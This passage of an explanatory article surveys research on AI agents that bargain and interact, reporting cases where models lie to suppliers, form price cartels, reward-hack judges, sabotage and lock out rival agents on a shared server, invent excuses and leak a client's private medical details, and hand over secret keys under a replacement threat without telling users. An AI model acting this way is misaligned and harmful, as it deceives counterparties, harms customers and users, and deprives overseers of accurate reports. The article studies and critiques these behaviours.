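| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, because each buyer's resistance determines what that buyer pays. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% against another copy of itself.

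Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, conceding 67% of its remaining margin per round, yet it had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, at 86.4%. It isn't clear from the tournament whether the opening prices or concessions caused these results, since the five models differ in many other ways.

When no price suited both sides, sellers running on GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below their own cost in 11.5% of negotiations, and sellers running on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. As a buyer, o3 exceeded its own price limit in only 0.10% of such cases. Rewarding a buyer only for its own profit would train it to get more sellers to sell at a loss.

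### Imitation against reinforcement

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and retrain it. In the first stage, the Qwen models imitated selected transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. In the second, they bargained with GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each scenario, and the update compared each attempt's reward *R* with the group:

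advantage = (*R* − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward gave up to 1 point for the model's share of the surplus and up to 1.5 more for well-formed commands and consistency, such as not accepting an offer worse than one the model had already refused.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases, and reinforcement learning then undid the gain. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Deal rates usually fell after imitation and rose after reinforcement learning. The larger model, as a seller, closed 97.3% of the possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning.

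The researchers trace this tension to the reward, whose surplus part is zero both for walking away and for closing a deal at a loss. If the model leaves a hopeless negotiation in four attempts and sells below cost in four others, all eight get the same surplus reward, so it doesn't learn to prefer leaving. Closing a profitable deal does earn a surplus reward, so the model learns to close deals in general, including some it should refuse.

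The smaller model's behaviour as a seller fits this account. When no price suited both sides, it broke its own limit against o3-mini 4.00% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.50% after reinforcement learning. It hadn't met o3-mini in training. The larger model's rate never exceeded 0.25%.

Multiplying a model's share of the surplus in completed deals by its deal rate gives the share it captured across all negotiations. By this measure, the larger model captured about 38% of the available surplus as a seller before training and at most about 34% after imitation. The 34% figure assumes that every deal gave it 68% of the surplus, the top of the range the researchers report for trained sellers across price levels. After reinforcement learning, it captured about 40%. Imitation had made this seller too unwilling to compromise, and reinforcement learning corrected that.

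As a buyer, the smaller model's share of the available surplus rose from about 12% to 28% after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it would have captured at most 20% even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the surplus it was partly meant to raise, and the reward's failure to separate good refusals from bad deals can't fully explain the drop. The points for format and consistency may have pulled the training away from bargaining, or the training may have been unstable. Bergemann and colleagues call the experiment a pilot study.

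The skills the models learned from imitation carried over to new situations. As a buyer against o3-mini, the smaller model captured 1.8% of the surplus on products in the cheapest fifth before imitation and 31.5% after, which suggests that it had learned to scale its offers to the value of the product. Neither training stage made the Qwen models more likely to push opponents into losses.

### One seller and several buyers

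In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller talks to several buyers in separate private conversations. It can't send enough messages to bargain fully with all of them, so it also has to choose whom to bargain with.

Suppose a seller has 12 messages for three buyers and can send no more than six to each. The buyers open at $60, $50 and $45, but their private budgets are $65, $100 and $70. A seller that concentrates on the first buyer can't get more than $65. One that uses a few messages to test all three may discover that the second buyer can pay up to $100.

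Leading models, including those built for reasoning, tended to pursue the highest early bid. Liu and colleagues trained a seller by rewarding it based on the surplus from its deal and penalizing it for offering or accepting a price below cost, a distinction that Bergemann and colleagues' reward did not make. The trained seller learned to open high and probe the buyers before settling on one. They report that it earned substantially more than leading models and also did well against buyers with unfamiliar styles and budgets.

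The penalty protects the seller's principal but not the buyers. A buyer who can't see the other conversations can't check a claim that someone else has offered $90. The surplus figures don't show whether the trained seller makes such claims, but a reward based on surplus doesn't discourage them.

### Training on a judge's scores

The reward in SOTOPIA's role-played scenes has to come from an LLM judge. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these scenes by having it play both characters. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored both characters on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, and the combined score became each character's reward. To assign credit, the method first spreads the final reward over the turns, then over the words within each turn.

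The researchers then had the trained model talk to the original in 100 conversations. It scored moderately higher on the dimensions they reported and much higher on ones it hadn't been trained on, such as empathy and seeking compromise. A GPT-5 model also judged this test, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-5's bias toward certain kinds of text.

An example from Jiang and colleagues shows a weakness in rewarding a model at the end of a conversation. The model plays Alex, who wants fried chicken tonight, while Sam wants to eat healthily. It proposes fried chicken now and promises a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as strategic commitment, a social skill. But the conversation ends before then, so the model gets the same reward whether or not Alex would keep the promise. A model trained this way could learn that promises are useful without learning to keep them.

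Training on the judge's score also led to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The small models repeated their instructions or mixed languages, and bad turns still got credit if the conversation ended well. The researchers had GPT-5 check every turn, gave no credit to turns that failed, and stopped training when problems became severe. Without these measures, training easily collapsed.

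Wang, Chong and colleagues reward each utterance instead. The model writes a short strategy and then a reply. A judge estimates, from 0 to 10, how fully the speaker has achieved its goal before and after the reply, and the reward measures how much of the remaining distance to 10 the reply covered. Going from 6 to 8 earns the same reward as going from 0 to 5, because both cover half of that distance. If the judge's scores for several alternative replies hardly differ, the method rewards the reply that best follows the strategy, because small differences may be noise.

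Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score from 6.74 to 8.78 on the full set of tasks and from 5.91 to 7.65 on the hard ones, in both cases above GPT-4o's score. The model first learned to imitate GPT-4o's best conversations, which produced about three quarters of the gain on the full set, and reinforcement learning produced the rest. GPT-4o was also the conversation partner and the judge, which may have favoured a model trained on its conversations. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the rewards, and three linguistics students who compared outputs in 50 situations also preferred those of the fully trained model.

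In SOTOPIA, imitation and reinforcement learning improved the same score, whereas in price bargaining their effects differed. One likely reason is that many SOTOPIA scenes are cooperative, so an agent seldom has to risk losing a deal to get more for itself.

Wang and colleagues' reward also penalizes some side effects. When the judge forecasts how a strategy will turn out, it deducts 1 or 2 points each if the strategy would give away a secret, break a social rule or damage the relationship. In a test on the hard tasks, removing this forecast from the reward lowered the relationship score from 3.40 to 2.96 and the goal score from 7.63 to 7.20. Both scores fell, so the model didn't have to damage the relationship to reach its goal in these scenes. But the test removed the whole forecast, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deductions. The relationship score can also stay high when a lie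 goes unnoticed.

### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured false claims directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. These are single messages, not exchanges, but the incentive is the same as a seller's. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred.

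In one training method, called rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the model's losing versions and trained it to imitate the winning ones. This method is simpler than the reinforcement learning described above. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments on both the winning and losing versions.

GPT-4o then checked new messages against the original product description, biography or article. In the table, a gain of 6 points means the trained model beat the untrained one in 56% of comparisons. The false-claim rates are percentages of messages.

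| Task and model | Gain, winners only | Gain, winners and comments | False claims before | After, winners only | After, winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.26 | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.41 | 3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.16 | 4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.44 | 7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
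| Social media, Llama | 2.82 | 2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product page didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the article said at least 78. Encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased, as did populist language, which isn't necessarily false.

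The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, because those figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. In three rounds of checking by GPT-4o, the untrained model's rate ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a change this small could be noise.

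Qwen's social media posts provide much stronger evidence. False claims rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and repeated checks gave almost the same figures. Qwen's sales pitches, however, became more misleading while winning hardly any more customers. Researchers could test whether selecting the audience's favourites caused such changes by training another copy of the model on versions chosen at random.

Results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with basic facts such as age and income, the models still won more often, and populism and misleading sales claims increased, but election disinformation did not change on average. In the social media task, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77% when it learned from comments but fell by 12% when it learned only from winning posts.

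The gain in sales carried over to people, who preferred a trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with the simulated customers. They compared only the text, so they never found out whether a product matched its description. El and Zou suggest that real users with outside knowledge might penalise invented details, which could reduce the problem.

### Where the false claims come from

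Some games require deception. Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Werewolf, where players received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, except that werewolves who were voted out early received less than 1 if their side won. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those who were eliminated, and manipulated votes more often.

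The percentages compare successful players with unsuccessful ones, so they don't measure how much training increased deception, but they do show which behaviors a reward for winning would strengthen. In SOTOPIA, the same training framework led to more compromise and empathy, according to the judge. The model and the reward were also different, but the setting may matter too, since a werewolf that tells the truth usually loses, while two friends choosing dinner can both do well without lying.

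Players in Lewis and colleagues' game didn't need to deceive each other. They could have stated their priorities honestly, and often would have gained from doing so. Agents built to maximise their own points still feigned interest, even though they had been trained on mostly honest conversations. Feigning interest was possible because players' values were hidden, and worthwhile because it could earn points and no rule penalised it.

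A competitive reward doesn't always have this effect. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate at the same time. It started with far more false claims than Qwen (7.78% against 1.66%), so its winning posts may have contained fewer of them than its average post. In PieArena's exercises, models that lied more gained almost no extra surplus. A reward based on surplus would do little to encourage lying in exercises like those, and more in settings where lying increases surplus.

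It is harder to say which rewards prevent deception. The clearest measured case of false claims falling is Llama's posts, but the same reward made Qwen's posts less accurate. Liu and colleagues penalize bad prices, and Wang and colleagues' deductions cover secrets, social rules and relationships but don't measure honesty separately. Bergemann and colleagues' three measures don't cover honesty either, so any of them could improve while lying increases or decreases.

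To separate the causes, researchers could train the same model in the same scenario with and without a penalty for false claims. El and Zou propose a similar approach, using automatic checks during training to suppress harmful behaviour, but they warn that such checks can't cover every kind. A model might also learn to mislead in ways that a judge misses, just as Jiang and colleagues' models found ways to earn reward for poor turns. A bargaining simulator makes false claims easier to catch because it stores the seller's true cost and every real offer. If a seller claims to have paid $80 for something that cost $50, or invents a rival bid, a program could compare the claim with the record and deduct points even if the buyer believed it.

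## Tests of deception, collusion and sabotage

A program can deduct points for false claims only after someone has decided which claims a negotiator may make. Suppose again that a buyer's agent may spend up to $300 on a bicycle. The agent could hide that limit by declining to discuss its budget, bluff about the limit by saying "I can't go above $240", or lie about a fact by claiming that a nearby shop is selling the same bicycle for $220.

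A successful bluff is still deception, since it gives the seller a false belief that saves the buyer money. People who defend bluffing reply that experienced negotiators don't take such statements at face value. Albert Carr argued this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, comparing business to poker, where bluffing isn't considered lying. Similarly, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a claim about what settlement a client would accept doesn't ordinarily count as one. Game theory also gives the defence some support, because rational players in the sealed-bid game shade their offers. An agent that announces its true limit can lose nearly everything, as Shah and colleagues' sellers did when they revealed their minimum.

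That last point shows only that an agent should keep its limit private. A buyer that won't discuss its budget and offers $220 has neither revealed its limit nor said anything false. The comparison with poker also requires both sides to know that bluffing is allowed, and someone selling one bicycle may assume that a company's software reports real figures. Bluffs can also prevent good deals. If the owner believes the buyer's limit is $240 and has another offer of $250, she sells to the other person, although this buyer would have paid $300. When one model bargains for millions of people, a reputation for bluffing hurts the principal who has only $240, because nobody believes the agent when it tells the truth.

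The defence of bluffing about one's own limit doesn't cover inventing a competing price at another shop. Sellers can discount what buyers say about their limits, because every buyer has a reason to understate them, but a seller may reasonably rely on a claim about a competing price. Models that lied more in PieArena also gained very little from it, so the practical case for allowing such lies is weak.

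### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should behave. It tells Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests, and almost never to lie to anyone. This rule lets Claude keep its principal's budget secret but not invent the shop. It is less clear whether the rule allows the $240 bluff. The constitution applies its honesty rules to sincere statements and exempts, for example, role-play that a user has set up. Two professionals might treat a stated limit as part of a ritual rather than a sincere statement, but a strict reading would forbid the bluff, especially when the other side may not know the ritual.

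OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gave less direct guidance in its 2025 versions. Its honesty rule barred the assistant from misleading the user, who in a negotiation is normally the party it represents. It also required the model to obey the law, which would rule out fraud but not the many less than candid tactics that fall short of fraud.

A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 (the developer's published report on the model's tests) describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more likely to go along with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows are false. This matters for bargaining because a firm would use a system prompt to tell its agent what to say to suppliers.

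### Lies to suppliers

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows how current models treat suppliers when trying to make money. In Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to earn as much as it can. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and handles complaints.

Models often recall prices incorrectly, so the researchers used a much narrower test of dishonesty than AI-LieDar did. They counted a false statement as dishonest only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning showed it had made the number up deliberately.

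All three models lied by this standard. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. Its current supplier had refused its request for that price. The new supplier matched the fake quote. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what a previous distributor had charged "for months", though it had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another was charging it $2.45, when the real price was $2.55.

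Besides lying about facts, as with the invented shop, the models treated their suppliers dishonestly in other ways. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. In runs earlier in 2026, it told models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. But lying wasn't necessary to win. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and made the most money, averaging $15,515. Opus 5.5, which lied repeatedly, averaged $9,235.

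In an earlier result, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception found in other recent Claude models and earned much less than they did. Honesty may not explain the whole gap, because the model's mistakes included falling for scam suppliers, and an honest agent can still check whom it is paying.

### A refund at any cost

Agents can also mistreat the other side when no profit is involved. *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) describes an experiment published by Vals AI, in which six models tried to get a client £350 back for a cancelled train journey. The client had missed the 28-day claim deadline by a week. She told the agent to do everything possible and warned that she couldn't answer questions. The researchers intercepted every email, and another model wrote the replies.

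Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented several reasons why the client couldn't confirm her identity to the bank, such as being abroad or having no phone signal. Claude Fable 5.1 found private messages about illness in the client's mailbox and passed the details to five organisations. It blamed the missed deadline on her family circumstances, a connection she had never made. Three of the models threatened to sue. Nobody got a refund, and the bank received 152 messages but opened no cases.

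The client's instruction encouraged agents to persist, and the software automatically prompted them to continue after they had finished a run. Neither told them to invent excuses. Opus 5.5 had the same instruction, sent eight messages and threatened nobody, though it lied to suppliers in the vending simulation. Each model had only one run, so the experiment can't rank them, but a model's restraint in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of its honesty in another.

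### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In these cases, one agent mistreats someone who isn't pursuing the same goal. Groups of agents can also produce bad outcomes that nobody would predict from testing one agent alone. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort such failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite a shared goal. Conflict is a failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable because it harms someone outside the group.

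The categories matter because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. A private channel between agents may prevent miscoordination and end a conflict, but it also makes collusion easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of all three, using groups of Claude models.

### How sellers agree on a price

The collusion test used a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers choose the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay $10 per unit, and 90 customers a day will pay up to $16. If all three charge $16, each sells 30 units and makes a $180 profit. A seller that drops its price to $15.99 takes every customer and makes about $539. The others then have to compete, which pushes the price down towards $10, where nobody makes a profit.

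Sellers who meet every day can avoid this if they care enough about tomorrow. Let *n* sellers share a daily profit of *M* equally, and let δ be the value of a dollar earned tomorrow relative to one earned today. If one betrayal ends the arrangement for good, keeping the price up is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)), while undercutting is worth *M* once. Keeping to the high price is therefore at least as good when

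δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three sellers need a δ of at least 0.67 and eight need at least 0.875, so in theory larger groups find it harder to collude.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a market, with equal wholesale prices, and gave each the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one pointed out in the first round that a price war would only cut everyone's margins, and offered to divide the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

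The researchers then removed every direct means of communication, and the agents used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, and it may be, because a seller has no reason to cut its price if it expects rivals to match the cut immediately. But sellers with the same costs also end up with identical prices when they compete fiercely, in this case close to $10. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price stayed above cost. Anthropic's account doesn't give that margin for the experiment without messages, so the explicit agreements are much clearer evidence of collusion.

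The researchers didn't tell the agents to fix prices, but they gave them a profit goal and, in one version, a way to talk in private. A human manager with both might also be tempted to fix prices. Competition law treats the two versions differently, because an agreement between rivals on a minimum price is illegal in the United States and the European Union, while a seller that only watches and matches public prices is usually within the law.

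In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in independent experiments. They built 15 scenarios and repeated each condition several times. They kept the agents' roles and goals fixed and changed only features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom. A program outside the conversation checked each run for failures. Seller agents came to keep prices high without any explicit channel for agreeing to do so. In another scenario, where agents competed for cheap computing time, two of them tacitly moved each other up the queue while others waited.

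The researchers also tried warning the agents not to collude and telling them to behave fairly. These instructions often failed when exploitation was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. So an agent's prompt can't be the only cause of collusion, and adding instructions to it doesn't reliably prevent collusion. Huang and colleagues recommend changing the environment, for example through audits or market rules that make collusion unprofitable.

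One of their risks is that, in bargaining, an agent that knows the other side's constraints can anchor its offers on them and take as much surplus as possible. This requires no lying or conspiracy, and to the agent's principal it is good negotiating. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether someone is judging the agent or the system as a whole.

### Cartels between vending machines

Models have formed price cartels for most of 2026 in Andon Labs' arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported in February on a cartel formed by Claude Opus 4.6. By June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* had reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an arena with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally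 prone to collude, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also dealt with its rivals far more often, which gave it more opportunities to collude.

Inc. Russia, a business news site, describes how one cartel collapsed in a later round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's sales of water fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked them to penalize or disqualify Opus 5.

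Opus 5 behaved worst overall, breaking 11 agreements with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. But customers benefit when an agent breaks a cartel agreement, because prices fall. A single count of misconduct therefore combines acts that harm different people.

Lying and collusion don't go together as neatly as one might expect:

| Model | Average balance, playing alone | Lies to suppliers | Price cartels in the arena |
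|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | In all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, according to Andon Labs, yet it kept inventing quotes. So a developer that trains a model not to fix prices can't assume the model has become more honest in general. The three models that formed no cartels played only four arena games, all against each other, so a partner more eager to collude might still lead them to do so.

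The system card for Opus 5 contrasts sharply with the model's record in the arena. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioural audit, and found that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. These findings can be consistent with the arena record because nobody in the arena asks the model to do anything wrong, and a cartel is a means to a goal it was legitimately given in its prompt. A score averaged over many situations can also improve while behaviour in one of them gets worse. Testing whether a single model refuses harmful requests is therefore a poor substitute for testing models with rivals present.

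According to Inc. Russia, the researchers themselves think the benchmark offers isolated observations more than a basis for firm comparisons. The models in the arena also knew that they were in a simulation and writing to other AIs, but Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the artificial setting makes the results irrelevant. He argues that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has established that current models do.

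Models could also report each other to a management inbox that accepted every complaint and never acted. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* treats this as a warning to firms, since an escalation route that can't change the outcome isn't oversight. The arena also provides little evidence of how agents behave when a regulator might act.

### Three agents on one server

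In the test of conflict, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a server running a Python program. Each copy had to rewrite the program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and put its own version into service, so they could not all succeed. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

Every model tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other more and more aggressively. They locked each other out of the server, shut down each other's programs, and disguised harmful code as harmless code or as another agent's work.

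This was primarily a failure of counterparty modelling. An agent that finds its work overwritten sees the same thing whether the other party is a saboteur or a colleague with different orders, so its conclusion depends on what it already believed. Asking a single question would usually have shown which it was.

The researchers sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. In a forced ending, one agent removed the others' access. In a passive ending, all but one agent gave up. In a truce, all three agreed to stand down or to some other arrangement. The remaining episodes were unresolved. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

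In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalating conflicts to their failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

### Peace, sometimes after a lockout

Mythos 5's 98% describes only how the episodes ended, which limits its value as evidence that stronger models settle conflicts better. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. These episodes are counted in the chart as truces. Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that removing the others' access would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, then weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable.

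Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better coordinated, and can take forceful action sooner. This is compatible with the stronger models usually reaching a better ending, if the ending is scored separately from what happened before it, because those models could also do more damage along the way. If an agent locks a server's owner out for an hour and then apologizes, the owner has still lost an hour of access. The share of episodes in which any agent used force, and how long the effects lasted, would be more useful measures than the share that ended well.

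The researchers didn't tell the agents to fight, but they created the conflict and gave every agent full administrative control of the machine. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a critical reading of the experiments, argues that these two conditions rarely occur together in normal use. The 98% figure is therefore evidence about how such conflicts end, not how often they happen. Anthropic says the test was inspired by behaviour it had observed in a real deployment, so the problem isn't purely hypothetical. Running the same episodes without administrative rights would show how much of the sabotage depended on that access.

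The agents in each episode were also copies of one model. When a Mythos 5 agent proposes a truce, the other two agents reason much as it does, which probably makes agreement easier. As with self-play in bargaining, the result may not hold on a server shared with another company's agents, and no cross-play version of the test has as much evidence behind it.

### The contest that two users lost

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by setting up a contest. Each would build its version, all three would run the same performance tests, and the fastest would stay. The agent working in Rust proposed this, noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win and calling the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself not to be seen choosing measures that favored it. Rust won, and the other two agents handed over the server.

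This is considerably better than sabotage, and it is also skilful negotiation. The Rust agent worked out what its counterparties would accept as neutral, then proposed a test that met that standard but favoured its own side. The others thought the procedure was fair and agreed to be bound by it before they knew the result.

The losing agents' users had not agreed to anything. A company might want TypeScript because its staff already know the language, which a speed test does not measure. In bargaining terms, the losing agents accepted a deal without checking whether it was better for their users than walking away, which here would have meant stopping and asking. The deal rate was 100%, but two of the three users got none of what they wanted.

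Only one version could stay in service, so two users had to be disappointed. The objection is that the agents made the choice for the users. A human contractor who found two others on the same site with incompatible plans would be expected to call the client before giving way. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* proposes that software outside the agents' control should decide when work has to stop and whether a task has met the user's requirements, so that agents can't negotiate these points away. That would protect the users, though each conflict would take up somebody's time.

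The contest also complicates training agents to be more cooperative. The principal needs an agent that is willing to end a conflict but asks before giving up the assignment, because an agent that never concedes gets into endless fights and one that concedes too readily serves its principal badly.

### Wasted work among agents with the same goal

When agents share a goal and can work in parallel, groups do reasonably well. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a forum for sharing what they learned. The group found 266 flaws and agents working separately found 21, with only 12 flaws found by both. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its discoveries were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the amount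 of text processed.

Agents start to have difficulty when they depend on each other's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text adventure game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, mainly by not editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and got their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

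Identical agents also tend to make identical choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. This tendency can bring down a shared system. When agents had to send jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate, each requested a slot up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. By Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this is closer to conflict than to miscoordination, since each agent wanted its own jobs to go first.

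Huang and colleagues found that groups with fixed roles did worst when the instructions were moderately ambiguous, because the agents' attempts to adapt clashed with their roles. Agents followed very clear instructions well and organised themselves when they had hardly any. Many business instructions are probably moderately ambiguous.

### Whom to believe

Agents with a common goal can still fail to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Mythos 5 groups voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts misled them. A single agent given all the facts was right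 nearly every time. In the groups that chose wrongly, agents either kept their decisive fact to themselves or didn't press it once the others seemed to agree.

The opposite danger is believing someone who lies. The researchers tested this by having a listener make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which road to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the researchers didn't tell the listener that any of them might lie. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by comparing them. If one scout says a road takes 20 minutes and another says 45, the listener can't tell which is wrong. If a third scout also says 20, the one who said 45 becomes suspect, and the listener should give that scout's reports less weight on roads that no other scout has seen.

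As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed at about 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to a program that ignored the lying scout once two others contradicted it. The models' ranking was the same across four scenarios.

This gives a more hopeful picture of lie detection than Among Us did, but a liar scripted to lie at a fixed rate is an easy opponent. It doesn't build up trust first or save its lies for the decisions that matter, and three honest scouts are always there to contradict it. A buyer dealing with one seller has no other account to check the seller's claims against. Comparing accounts also wouldn't have exposed the lies that Opus 5.5 told its suppliers, since no supplier could see what the others had charged.

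Skepticism alone isn't enough, because an agent that distrusts every claim with only one supporter would do worse in the hiring test, where such a claim was correct. People deter lying with reputations, contracts and courts, but Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet.

Real attackers also offer something in return for compliance. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes an experiment by the research company AE Studio, in which coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret key. Other agents ran a forum that held the solution, but they first demanded that the coding agents hand over the key and install an unknown program. The coding agents gave up the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the program in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums.

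When agents were told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the unknown program, compared with 19% without that threat. The threat pressured them to succeed, but the instructions explicitly said not to share the key. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material, so a principal who chooses a cheaper model may face a higher risk of leaks.

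Most agents didn't report what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that handed over the key to join the forum, 8 told their users without being asked, and all 43 admitted it when the researchers asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the program, 15 volunteered the fact and 109 admitted it when asked. A principal whose agent deals with strangers can therefore learn a good deal by asking it after each negotiation what it gave away.

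## Agents in real trades and live systems

Most of the goods in the experiments so far were imaginary. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office.

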